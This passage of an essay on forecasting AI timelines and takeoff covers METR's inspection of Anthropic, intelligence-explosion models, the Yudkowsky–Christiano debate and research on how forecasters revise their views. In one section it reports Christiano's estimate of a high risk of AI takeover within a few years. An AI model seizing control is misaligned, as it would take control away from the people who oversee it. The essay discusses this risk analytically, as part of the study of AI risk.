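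Forecasters should count the unseen period from the last time outsiders could see inside a company, even if its last release was earlier. METR's work at Anthropic ended on October 29, so in early December the unseen period is about five weeks. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, that equals a little over two months of progress at the old rate. Adding the four months between training and release for Mythos to METR's estimate would count much of the same progress twice. OpenAI and Google have had no comparable assessment, so forecasts about them need an allowance closer to the full one in the table.

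The forecaster should write these probabilities down before the next inspection and revise them if the inspectors find nothing unusual. Otherwise, hidden progress could become an excuse of the kind Spee's judges used. In this example, if an inspection found an ordinary pace and a lead of a month or two, the probability in the bottom row should fall close to zero for that lab.

### Inspections and disclosure rules

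METR's access has grown quickly. In October 2025 it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic. METR (2025) says it saw drafts with and without redactions and got more evidence by asking follow-up questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about the pace of progress. Yet METR's team did not expect the acceleration it found at Anthropic in the autumn, so a brief review of several companies can apparently miss something that eleven weeks at one of them will reveal.

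Evaluators who stay inside a company should be able to report faster still. On October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessors have. They can publish without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. For the acceleration report, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. McCandlish says the two arrangements are separate, so it is not yet clear whether the narrower redaction rights would have let METR publish more of what it found.

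METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for this work, though AI companies have given it free use of their models. It also needs their permission to do the work again. This dependence is a reason to want more than one evaluator, and access that a company can't withdraw after an unwelcome report.

Disclosure rules depend less on a single evaluator, but companies can write them loosely. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to meet a requirement in the version of its scaling policy then in force. For some models in internal use, the company had to publish within 30 days how they affected its existing risk analysis. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal use at all. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.

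Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that companies should share concrete information, such as benchmark results and survey data. A disclosure rule would have to apply when a company starts using a model internally to help forecasters, because a model like Model 2 has no release date. It should also require the same measurements every time. Otherwise a company can switch to a flattering test, or drop one just as it becomes informative. A quarterly score for the best internal model on a fixed index would reveal very little about how the company trained the model.

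Such a rule would also make silence more informative. Suppose it raised the chance of hearing about a private Automated Coder from 50% to 90%. If the forecaster still heard nothing, their 15% estimate would fall to under 2% instead of 8.5%. The time saved may matter even more. In the earlier calculation, a 12-month reporting delay left no time for learning, while a two-month delay would leave ten months.

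## Updating on takeoff separately from timelines

Forecasters with full access to every lab would know much more about how close AI is to automating research, but they would still disagree about how fast AI would improve afterwards. Some evidence is relevant to one of these questions but has little bearing on the other.

METR's report on Anthropic can shorten timelines without implying a fast takeoff. Tadepalli points out that the report covers only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines think the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) will be slow because companies will need data from fields outside AI research. The report provides no evidence about whether they are right. Someone who expected a SAR in 2035 and TED-AI ten years later could reasonably move the first date to 2028 and keep the ten-year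 gap.

Evidence can also point to a faster takeoff and a later start. Suppose researchers discover that current methods lack something basic, which will delay a SAR by three years, but companies keep building data centres and quadruple the computing power they use for training each year. By the time the SAR arrives, a training run will use 64 times as much. Under the usual rule for choosing a model's size, the computing power needed to run one copy grows only with the square root of the computing power used to train it, as Eth and Davidson (2025) explain in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Each copy will therefore need eight times as much computing power to run. A company that uses its training chips to run the finished model could then run eight times as many copies as it could have three years earlier.

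### The feedback loop

In a takeoff driven by software alone, AI systems do research and find better algorithms. These let the same chips run more AI systems, or more capable ones, which then do more research. But researchers tend to find the easiest ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work.

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these two forces compete. In the model, a company has a fixed amount of hardware, which can run only one AI at first, and every AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

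What happens next depends on how many papers the second doubling takes. Eth and Davidson try six papers, three times as many as before, and then three papers, which is 1.5 times as many. Continuing at the same ratios gives these two runs:

| Doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, growing 1.5-fold | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
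| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 5th | 16 | 162 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take 19 years in the first run and seven and a half months in the second. Eth and Davidson call the second case a software intelligence explosion.

If each doubling takes *k* times as much research as the one before, and the number of AI researchers also doubles, then

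time for the next doubling = time for the last one × *k*/2.

Progress speeds up if *k* is below 2 and fades if it is above 2. Economists usually write the condition in terms of the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Since *k* = 2^(1/*r*), the condition for an explosion is

*r* > 1.

In the two runs *r* is about 0.6 and 1.7.

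Research gets harder in both runs, so diminishing returns alone can't rule out an explosion. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the case against one by Naam, Garicano and Imas, who argue that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find and that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Both claims are probably true, but they would rule out an explosion only if each doubling required more than twice as much research as the one before.

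Progress can also become much faster without continuing to accelerate. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation could shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If *r* is below 1, progress will then slow, but the first few months could still bring more change than governments are ready for.

### Why there is so little evidence about takeoff

Forecasters could track AI's progress toward a SAR for years by the length of the tasks it completes and the share of code it writes. But they can measure the loop only once AI does enough of the research to have a noticeable effect. Suppose AI provides 2% of a lab's research effort and a better model doubles that contribution. Total effort rises by 2%, too little to notice in a lab that is also doubling its staff. If AI provides half the effort, the same improvement raises the total by 50%.

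Even then, the early signs can be too small to see. In the toy model, the first three doublings take 5.7 months if *k* is 1.9, which leads to an explosion, and 6.3 months if *k* is 2.1, which doesn't. Any real measurement would be too imprecise to distinguish the two cases at that point. By the tenth doubling, the totals are 16 and 25 months.

The conditions that matter most also haven't occurred yet. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says nobody knows how AI would progress with far more research talent than computing power. He thinks progress could nearly stop or "go vertical".

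Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made the most careful attempt so far to measure the loop. They split it into three links, and progress keeps accelerating by itself if

*r* × *a* × *b* > 1.

Here *r* is still the return to research, *a* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *b* is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient. In the toy model, each doubling of efficiency doubles research effort, so *a* × *b* is 1 and only *r* matters.

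The condition is met if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of their own productivity gains that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop would then be about 60% as strong as the condition requires, though they also see evidence that the figure is rising.

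They published this in September, before METR's report on Anthropic, but the later numbers lead to much the same conclusion. In the year METR studied, Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of ordinary progress, or roughly 28 points on the ECI at its recent pace. Cotra estimates that researchers are now about ten times as productive. A tenfold rise over 28 points works out to just under 9% per point, and total research effort, which also includes experiments, must have grown by less. So even an uplift this large doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. This is an average, though, and the figure could be higher for the last few points.

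The 15% threshold is very uncertain because it assumes that *r* is about 1. Cunningham and colleagues show that if AI progresses steadily, *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The estimates they collect for growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining small models to tenfold a year for all of training. If research effort triples each year, *r* is about 0.4 at the low end and 2.1 at the high end. The low value raises the threshold to about 40%, while the high value lowers it to about 7%, which a loop at 9% has already crossed.

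Labs could narrow this down by publishing their research budgets. If a lab spends its money sensibly, each ECI point should raise research productivity by roughly the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in copies that the point is worth. Older studies imply that a point is worth about 15–30% more copies. A lab would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that share for any lab.

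In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they don't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### What could slow a takeoff

Researchers test ideas by training models, so a shortage of chips may limit progress before a shortage of ideas does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If a company has a fixed number of chips, more AI researchers have to share them. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AIs then raises research effort by only 41%. In the explosive run, where the work for each doubling grows 1.5-fold, each doubling would take 6%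 longer than the last, so progress would gradually slow.

But better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency also lets the company run twice as many experiments on the same chips, research effort doubles again and the explosion returns. This works only if small experiments remain informative, because running more of them won't find the best new methods if their advantage appears only in very large models.

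Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled although computing power for training did not grow any faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without extra computing power. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He updated strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, which he says "could still go either way".

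Davidson also challenges people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up at Anthropic. Progress did get faster, so if AI provided little extra labour, each unit of research effort must have achieved more than people thought, which would strengthen a different link in the loop. The main way to avoid this conclusion is to show that another input grew faster, as it would have if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic had more computing power for experiments.

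Training can also take months, and an algorithm that improves how models learn is of little use until a company has trained a model with it. By the fifth doubling of the explosive run, improvements arrive every 19 days, which is too fast for a company whose training runs last three months to use each one as it arrives. Doubling the efficiency of training would let the company cut a run to six weeks, but the new model would then be only as good as the last one. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining will slow an explosion but not necessarily prevent it. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, don't require retraining.

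Some research steps have to happen in order. If ten experiments take a week each and each depends on the result of the previous one, they take ten weeks whether there are a hundred AIs or a million. Cotra makes the related point that a team of ten people doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done as one person. The toy model instead assumes that twice as many AIs write twice as many papers. In the explosive run, progress fades unless doubling the number of AIs raises useful output by more than 50%.

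Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from code that AI can improve and the other half from design choices that it can't. Even if AI cut the first half to nothing, the total cost would only halve. A lab could see several months of real acceleration before progress stalled. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and least in designing new architectures.

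The toy model leaves out a feedback loop that pushes the other way, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips. This loop is slower because companies have to make the chips and build the data centres, but it could restart a takeoff that had stalled for lack of computing power.

### The Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human feedback, argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff for years. In a 2018 essay, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so even his "slow takeoff" would be the fastest growth in history. He reasoned that before anyone builds an enormously useful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one and make money from it.

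Yudkowsky did not expect AI's economic effects to build up gradually. The differences between ape and human brains are fairly small, but only humans went to the Moon. He thought AI might likewise have a modest effect on the economy until it passed some threshold, and then improve too quickly for anyone to adjust. He also doubted that regulators would let AI transform much of the economy before that point.

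Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speeds at length in late 2021, and much of the debate was about past events. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the program that beat a top Go player in 2016, should have surprised anyone with Christiano's view. Christiano said it hadn't particularly surprised him and asked Yudkowsky to name something in the future that would, but they struggled to find anything. Both expected AI to improve as companies spent more on it, with occasional surprises. They disagreed mainly about a period that had not started yet, so for nearly everything they could observe in the meantime, the likelihood ratio between their views was close to 1.

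The International Mathematical Olympiad was one of the few exceptions. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would be capable of a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests up to then. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold-medal ability by the end of 2025.

In February 2022, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%. His timelines would shorten because the medal would directly show that AI was further along than he had thought. A hard takeoff would seem more likely because the medal would suggest that progress depended more on how hard people worked on a problem than on steady scaling, so a burst of effort could produce sudden gains. He added that a gold medal without solving the hardest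 problem would move his forecasts in the same direction, but less far.

That happened in July 2025, when the gold-medal systems solved every problem except the hardest. Yudkowsky had thought this result at least twice as likely as Christiano had. Anyone who had trusted the two equally on this sort of question should then have favoured Yudkowsky by about two to one.

The result showed that Christiano had underestimated how fast AI would learn mathematics, but it showed very little about takeoff, because AI had hardly begun to contribute to its own development. The details even fit Christiano's general picture, in which a slightly worse system comes first, since a Google DeepMind system had finished one point short of gold, though only a year earlier. The medal was therefore better evidence for shorter timelines than for a hard takeoff, even though Christiano had planned to revise his views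 on both substantially.

### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano now sounds much more alarmed. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. In public lectures that month, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there was a high risk that AI would take over within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He said no quantitative model supports such a number and any figure is a subjective opinion.

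Two recent developments changed his mind about speed: how well AI performs in mathematics and computer science research, and evidence from METR and Anthropic that progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power.

Christiano also thinks AI could speed up machine learning research as it has mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he told his audience AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same became true of machine learning. He acknowledged that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power, but noted that it also gets far more attention and money. His 2022 argument about bursts of effort is similar.

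The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weaker for takeoff than for timelines. AI can check many proofs on a single computer, but a new way of training models may need a large experiment before anyone knows whether it works. The advances in mathematics are good evidence that AI can produce original ideas, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve itself with a fixed number of chips.

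Christiano's new forecast is also hard to reconcile with his old one, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If superintelligence arrives in 2027 and then makes output double within a year, the four-year doubling will almost certainly not have happened first, and Yudkowsky would have been closer on that measure. In other ways events have gone as Christiano expected, with each generation of models somewhat more useful than the last and companies earning billions from them. Zvi remarks that, except for the timing, Christiano might have described a very similar world in 2016. Christiano seems to have changed his timelines far more than his account of how takeoff works.

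### Erdil's case for slower progress

Ege Erdil says his main disagreement with Christiano and Kokotajlo is about the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. He puts the chance of such an explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, though Patel summarizes his view as 20% before 2029. For it to happen, AI would have to use a fixed stock of chips, and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data, more and more efficiently. The loop would also have to continue through enough tenfold gains to fit about ten years of progress into six months before it faded. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin to justify a high probability.

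This is a stronger condition than the threshold in the toy model. A loop can start above the threshold and fall below it after three or four doublings, and Erdil could accept everything METR found and still expect that. The weakness in his argument is that the same lack of evidence makes it hard to be confident the loop will slow down this way, though his estimate of 10–20% allows for this. He and Kokotajlo agree that even his probability is high enough for the world to need a plan.

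Kokotajlo thinks research will probably accelerate greatly once AI can do all of it. He expects the faster research to remove many of AI's current weaknesses, including its need for so much data, which is one of the limits Erdil's argument relies on.

To see how new evidence should affect such forecasts, it helps to split them in two:

chance of an explosion by 2029 = chance of automated research by then × chance that automation leads quickly to an explosion.

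A forecaster could get to 15% by multiplying 60% by 25%, or 20% by 75%. If a lab then automated its research in 2027, the first forecaster should move to about 25% and the second to about 75%. Erdil's explanation suggests that he is more like the first. Someone who knew only that both had said 15% couldn't predict how either would respond.

Model results need the same care. Lifland and colleagues report that a toy model of Davidson's gives superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. A forecaster who gives that assumption a 40% chance can't use one year as their median forecast.

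### What to watch for

A few observations could indicate which side is right before anyone has a SAR. The pace of progress is the most direct, but it is useful only if the lab or an outside evaluator also reports how fast the lab's computing power is growing. No single measurement will settle the question, because a temporary speedup and the start of an intelligence explosion look alike for several months.

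| What to watch | Favours a fast takeoff | Favours a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress while computing power grows at its usual rate | Keeps rising well beyond twice the old rate | Stays near twice the old rate, although staff report more and more uplift |
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Rises above 15% | Stays near 9% or falls |
| Experiments | Methods that AI finds in small tests also work in large models | Extra AI researchers add little because they are waiting for chips |
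| Source of AI's improvements | New architectures and training methods | Mostly faster code, which gets close to its limits |
| Length of real research tasks that agents complete | Catches up with the benchmark trend | Falls further behind, as Naam found at OpenAI between June and October |
| Ability outside AI research | Improves about as fast as research ability | Lags further and further behind |

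## Checking how often and how far to revise

A forecaster who follows all these signs will find some reason to revise almost every week. How often to revise, and how far, is partly an empirical question. Researchers have tracked how thousands of people revised their forecasts and then checked who turned out to be right.

### What accurate forecasters do

Some of the best evidence comes from a contest that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. People gave probabilities for world events and could change them until the question closed. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed 481 of these questions, half of which ran for 81 days or less. Their analysis covered 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

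For each person, they recorded how often the forecasts changed, how large the changes were, and how often the person re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on a random half of the questions and compared them with accuracy on the other half, so luck on particular questions couldn't produce the result. These are the average Brier scores, where lower is better and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5:

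| Habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 0.29 |
| Large, frequent changes | 0.37 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 0.39 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 0.43 |

On average, people made two forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 20 percentage points. Superforecasters, the top 2% in each season, made about five forecasts and changed their estimates by 11 points once they worked in teams.

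Small changes and frequent changes both seem to be associated with accuracy, but for different reasons. People who made small changes had usually started with a good forecast, so they had little to correct. People who revised often made first forecasts no better than anyone else's, but they followed the news more closely and their last forecasts were especially accurate. Those who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse.

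Shrinking revisions can make forecasts less accurate. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been 30% smaller, and the scores got up to 4% worse. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved the scores by 0.3%, and about two-thirds of people would have done better with larger changes. The contest also randomly assigned some people to an hour of training, which taught them to start from base rates and combine several sources. The trained people made changes that were 12% smaller and forecast more accurately, although nobody had told them to make smaller changes.

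### A test for swinging too much

Forecasters on long questions can't wait for a Brier score. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a check that works earlier, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the right forecast was. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero once the forecaster is sure. They measure movement by squaring each change in the forecast and adding up the squares. If the forecaster is rational and will eventually learn the answer, then

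expected sum of squared changes = *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the first forecast.

A person about to see two coin tosses initially puts the chance of two heads at 25%, so the formula gives 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875.

| Tosses | Forecast | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 25% → 0% → 0% | 0.0625 |

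Half the time the first toss is heads and half the time it is tails, so the average is 0.1875, as it should be.

The rule follows from conservation of expected evidence. When a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). Since *q* must equal *p* on average, this expression averages zero. This holds at every step, so a forecaster can apply the test before a question closes by comparing the movement and the fall in uncertainty so far.

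Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives by the end of 2028. They go up to 70% when an impressive model comes out, down to 35% after a disappointing test, and then to 65%, 30% and 60% as the news changes. The squared changes add up to 0.515, but the forecaster's uncertainty is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%, so the revisions have not reduced it overall. If a SAR then arrives in time, the final move to 100% raises the total to 0.675, nearly three times the expected 0.24. If none arrives, the total is 0.875.

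A single question can't prove that this person is irrational. The total can't be negative, so for a rational person the chance that it reaches 0.675 when its average is 0.24 could be as high as 0.24/0.675, or 36%. Ten questions like this would be much stronger evidence, because the total would be at least 6.75 when 2.4 was expected. For a formal test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total of at least 3. The person's mistake is that their high forecasts keep coming back down and their low ones keep coming back up, so at 70% they could have predicted the next move.

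Too little movement is also a warning sign. If someone climbs from 40% to 100% in twelve steps of five points, the squared changes add up to only 0.03. That can happen once by chance, but someone who does it on most questions is reacting too weakly to each piece of news.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters from the same contest, they found about 20% more movement than there should have been. People who swung too much on one event tended to do so on others. Atanasov and colleagues also ran the test and found the right amount of movement only among people who made small changes. This and their finding that most people should have made larger changes can both be true, because people can swing back and forth too much and still finish short of the forecast the evidence supported.

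### When the evidence arrives in lumps

Forecasting habits that work on 81-day questions about world politics may not suit AI. Atanasov and colleagues note that many of the clues in the contest were subtle, such as shifts in public mood or new economic figures. They warn that their findings may not apply where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, which release a few very informative results. Forecasting AI is more like forecasting a drug trial. Most weeks bring only product launches and benchmark scores, but occasionally an outside evaluator publishes something more informative, such as the results of eleven weeks inside a leading lab.

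A very large revision can be rational in such a field. A forecaster who starts at 40% should expect total movement of 0.24, which is equivalent to 96 changes of five points or six changes of twenty. The same movement can also come from a single report that reveals the answer. The forecast then has a 40% chance of rising by 60 points and a 60% chance of falling by 40, so the average squared change is again 0.24.

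Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If a forecaster starts at 30%, a benchmark score with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 should move them to 32%, and a report with a ratio of 10 should move them to 81%. A forecaster who moves up ten points in each case moves about five times too far for the score and only about a fifth as far as they should for the report.

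Small revisions also worked in the contest because the first forecasts were good. Forecasters could check how often presidents in similar trouble had lost power. There are no past SARs to count, so first forecasts about AI are likely to be much worse. Someone who realises their first forecast was badly wrong should make a large change, even if contest winners rarely do.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

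Few AI forecasters have published enough revisions for anyone to study the pattern, but the AI Futures Project has. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts. The earlier ones come from the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, and the later ones come from its three 2026 updates. The group uses AGI to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Stated reason |
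|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | AGI | 2029 | – |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | None recorded, but he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | An argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | A conversation with Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | About 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | None recorded, but the group had a new model |
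| April 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Mid-2028, from late 2029 | Time horizons growing faster; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027, from mid-2028 | New anchors and better data |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027, from the end of 2028 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The milestone changes partway down the table, so the dates don't form a single series. Even the AGI rows aren't perfectly consistent, because the group reconstructed some of the older forecasts from remarks about slightly different events.

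Timelines lengthened in 2025 more because of arguments than because of new facts. Kokotajlo lengthened his in February after work by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, though he suspected that disappointing news about pretraining had made him more receptive to it. Lifland's AGI median went from 2031 in April to 2033 in July and 2035 in November. In July he cited a new fact, METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down, but also corrections to the group's earlier model. In November he cited early results from the group's new model. Versions of the earlier model had helped bring his median forward from 2035, so part of the lengthening may have reversed a change that he should never have made.

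The AI Futures Project's April 2026 revision mixed new facts with new assumptions. The project added newly tested models to its data and switched to METR's revised set of tasks. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and he lowered the 80% horizon that an AC would need from three years to one.

A simple extrapolation gives a rough idea of which change mattered more. From an 80% horizon of one hour, with 2,000 working hours in a year, reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster rate alone cuts that to 50 months, and the lower requirement then cuts it to 44. So about three-quarters of the change comes from the doubling time, which reflected new models, the new tasks and a second look at old data. (The group's full model is more complicated, and its date moved by only about a year and a half.)

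The group described August's change as slight, but Kokotajlo's median for an AC went from 27 months away in April to 15 months away in August. Only four and a half months of that drop came from time passing. Most of the rest seems to have come from modelling, since the group had added coding uplift and revenue to a forecast that used to rely on time horizons. The forecast also used old projections of computing power. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead notes that nobody had updated them since December, although he now expected more investment in AI than he had then.

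A new fact was clearly the main cause of the November change, but the size of the change also depended on a model that three months earlier had assigned such an acceleration a very low probability.

Forecasters can separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of new data by running the new model on the old data. Suppose last year's model gave 2032 with last year's data, and this year's model gives 2034 with this year's data. If the new model gives 2035 with last year's data, then changing the model added three years and the new data subtracted one. A reader who saw only the move from 2032 to 2034 would wrongly conclude that the new data pointed to slower AI progress.

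### Did the group swing too much?

Kokotajlo's dates went earlier, then later, then earlier again, but the dates alone can't show that he overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however wild, there is some process under which a rational forecaster would commonly produce it. It is possible to tell when a probability has moved too much because it must stay between 0 and 1, but a date has no such limits. Whether a two-year change is large depends on the forecaster's uncertainty. It is large if they were sure of the date to within a year, and small if they were only sure to within thirty.

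The test works for dates if the forecaster also publishes how uncertain their forecast is. The expected sum of squared changes then equals the expected fall in the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With changes measured in years, the squared changes in Kokotajlo's median date for AGI between August 2021 and April 2026 add up to about 10. If his standard deviation had fallen from five years to three over that period, the expected sum would be 25 − 9, or 16, and he would have revised somewhat less than expected. The comparison is rough, because the test applies to averages and he published medians, but it doesn't support the charge that he revised too much.

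A median can also move a long way while the near-term probabilities hardly change. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for an AC moved from mid-2032 to January 2030, but in both forecasts he gave a 10% chance of an AC by about mid-2027. Someone planning for the next year would have learned almost nothing from his revision. They would do better to track the probability of an AC by a fixed date, such as the end of 2027, and apply the test to that.

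### Have forecasters been too slow?

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over the previous eighteen months.

| Forecaster | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and the public | Too slow by the most | Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026; they had $100 billion by July |
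| AI researchers | Too slow | In a survey in December 2024, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054; it did so in September 2026 |
| AI company leaders | Slightly too fast | What they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen |
| *AI 2027* | Slightly too fast overall | But it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion |

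Todd includes his own forecasts from August 2025, when he was a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more than most of the panel expected, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached it in April.

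The Forecasting Research Institute had seen the same pattern in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did win gold by then, so both forecasts were far too low, but the experts were closer. Superforecasters earn the title on geopolitical questions, where forecasters who make frequent small updates tend to be more accurate. Their poor results on AI are a good reason to doubt that this skill transfers to a field with few useful base rates.

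Still, a long list of misses overstates how wrong forecasters were, because most of the misses happened for the same reason. AI capabilities kept growing at the faster rate that began around 2024, and ten benchmarks that beat expectations because of this are closer to one surprise than to ten. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, as most correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd himself was too optimistic about revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026. The assessment also depends on when forecasts are scored. The AI Futures Project graded progress as further behind *AI 2027* in February 2026 than in August.

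Most of these results come from single forecasts. They show that people expected too little, but not that they were slow to change their minds afterwards. To test that, someone would have to compare successive forecasts from the same people.

Todd explains why his own early forecasts were too low. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one. That was reasonable then, but it should not have stayed reasonable for long. If each quarter's results were twice as likely under the fast trend as under the old one, four quarters would raise a forecaster's confidence in the fast trend from 50% to 94%.

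Todd had also misread low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a hard test has gained only two points, and someone who expects another two-point gain will predict 6% next. If scores at that stage tend to double, the next results will be 8%, 16% and 32%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that.

### Late or too far?

Other forecasters besides Lifland and his colleagues changed their minds in the autumn of 2026. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Earlier in the year, Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. But in a November 13 essay, quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he wrote that AI might match the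 best human AI researchers within "a couple of years", and possibly within months. He also predicted in the essay that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

Patel changed his mind before METR's report came out on November 5, though his reversal is often grouped with the reactions to it. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) quotes an October 15 interview in which he already thought AI that matches people in every cognitive area was a couple of years away. He also described a recent conversation with someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months but would not say why. He gives AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind.

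His case supports Zvi's view that many of the November revisions should have come months earlier. The AI Futures Project had warnings too. In April it noted that some company researchers it respected expected automated AI research sooner than it did, and said so in private as well as in public. It gave these claims some weight, but not much. In August it was still using the December projections of computing power.

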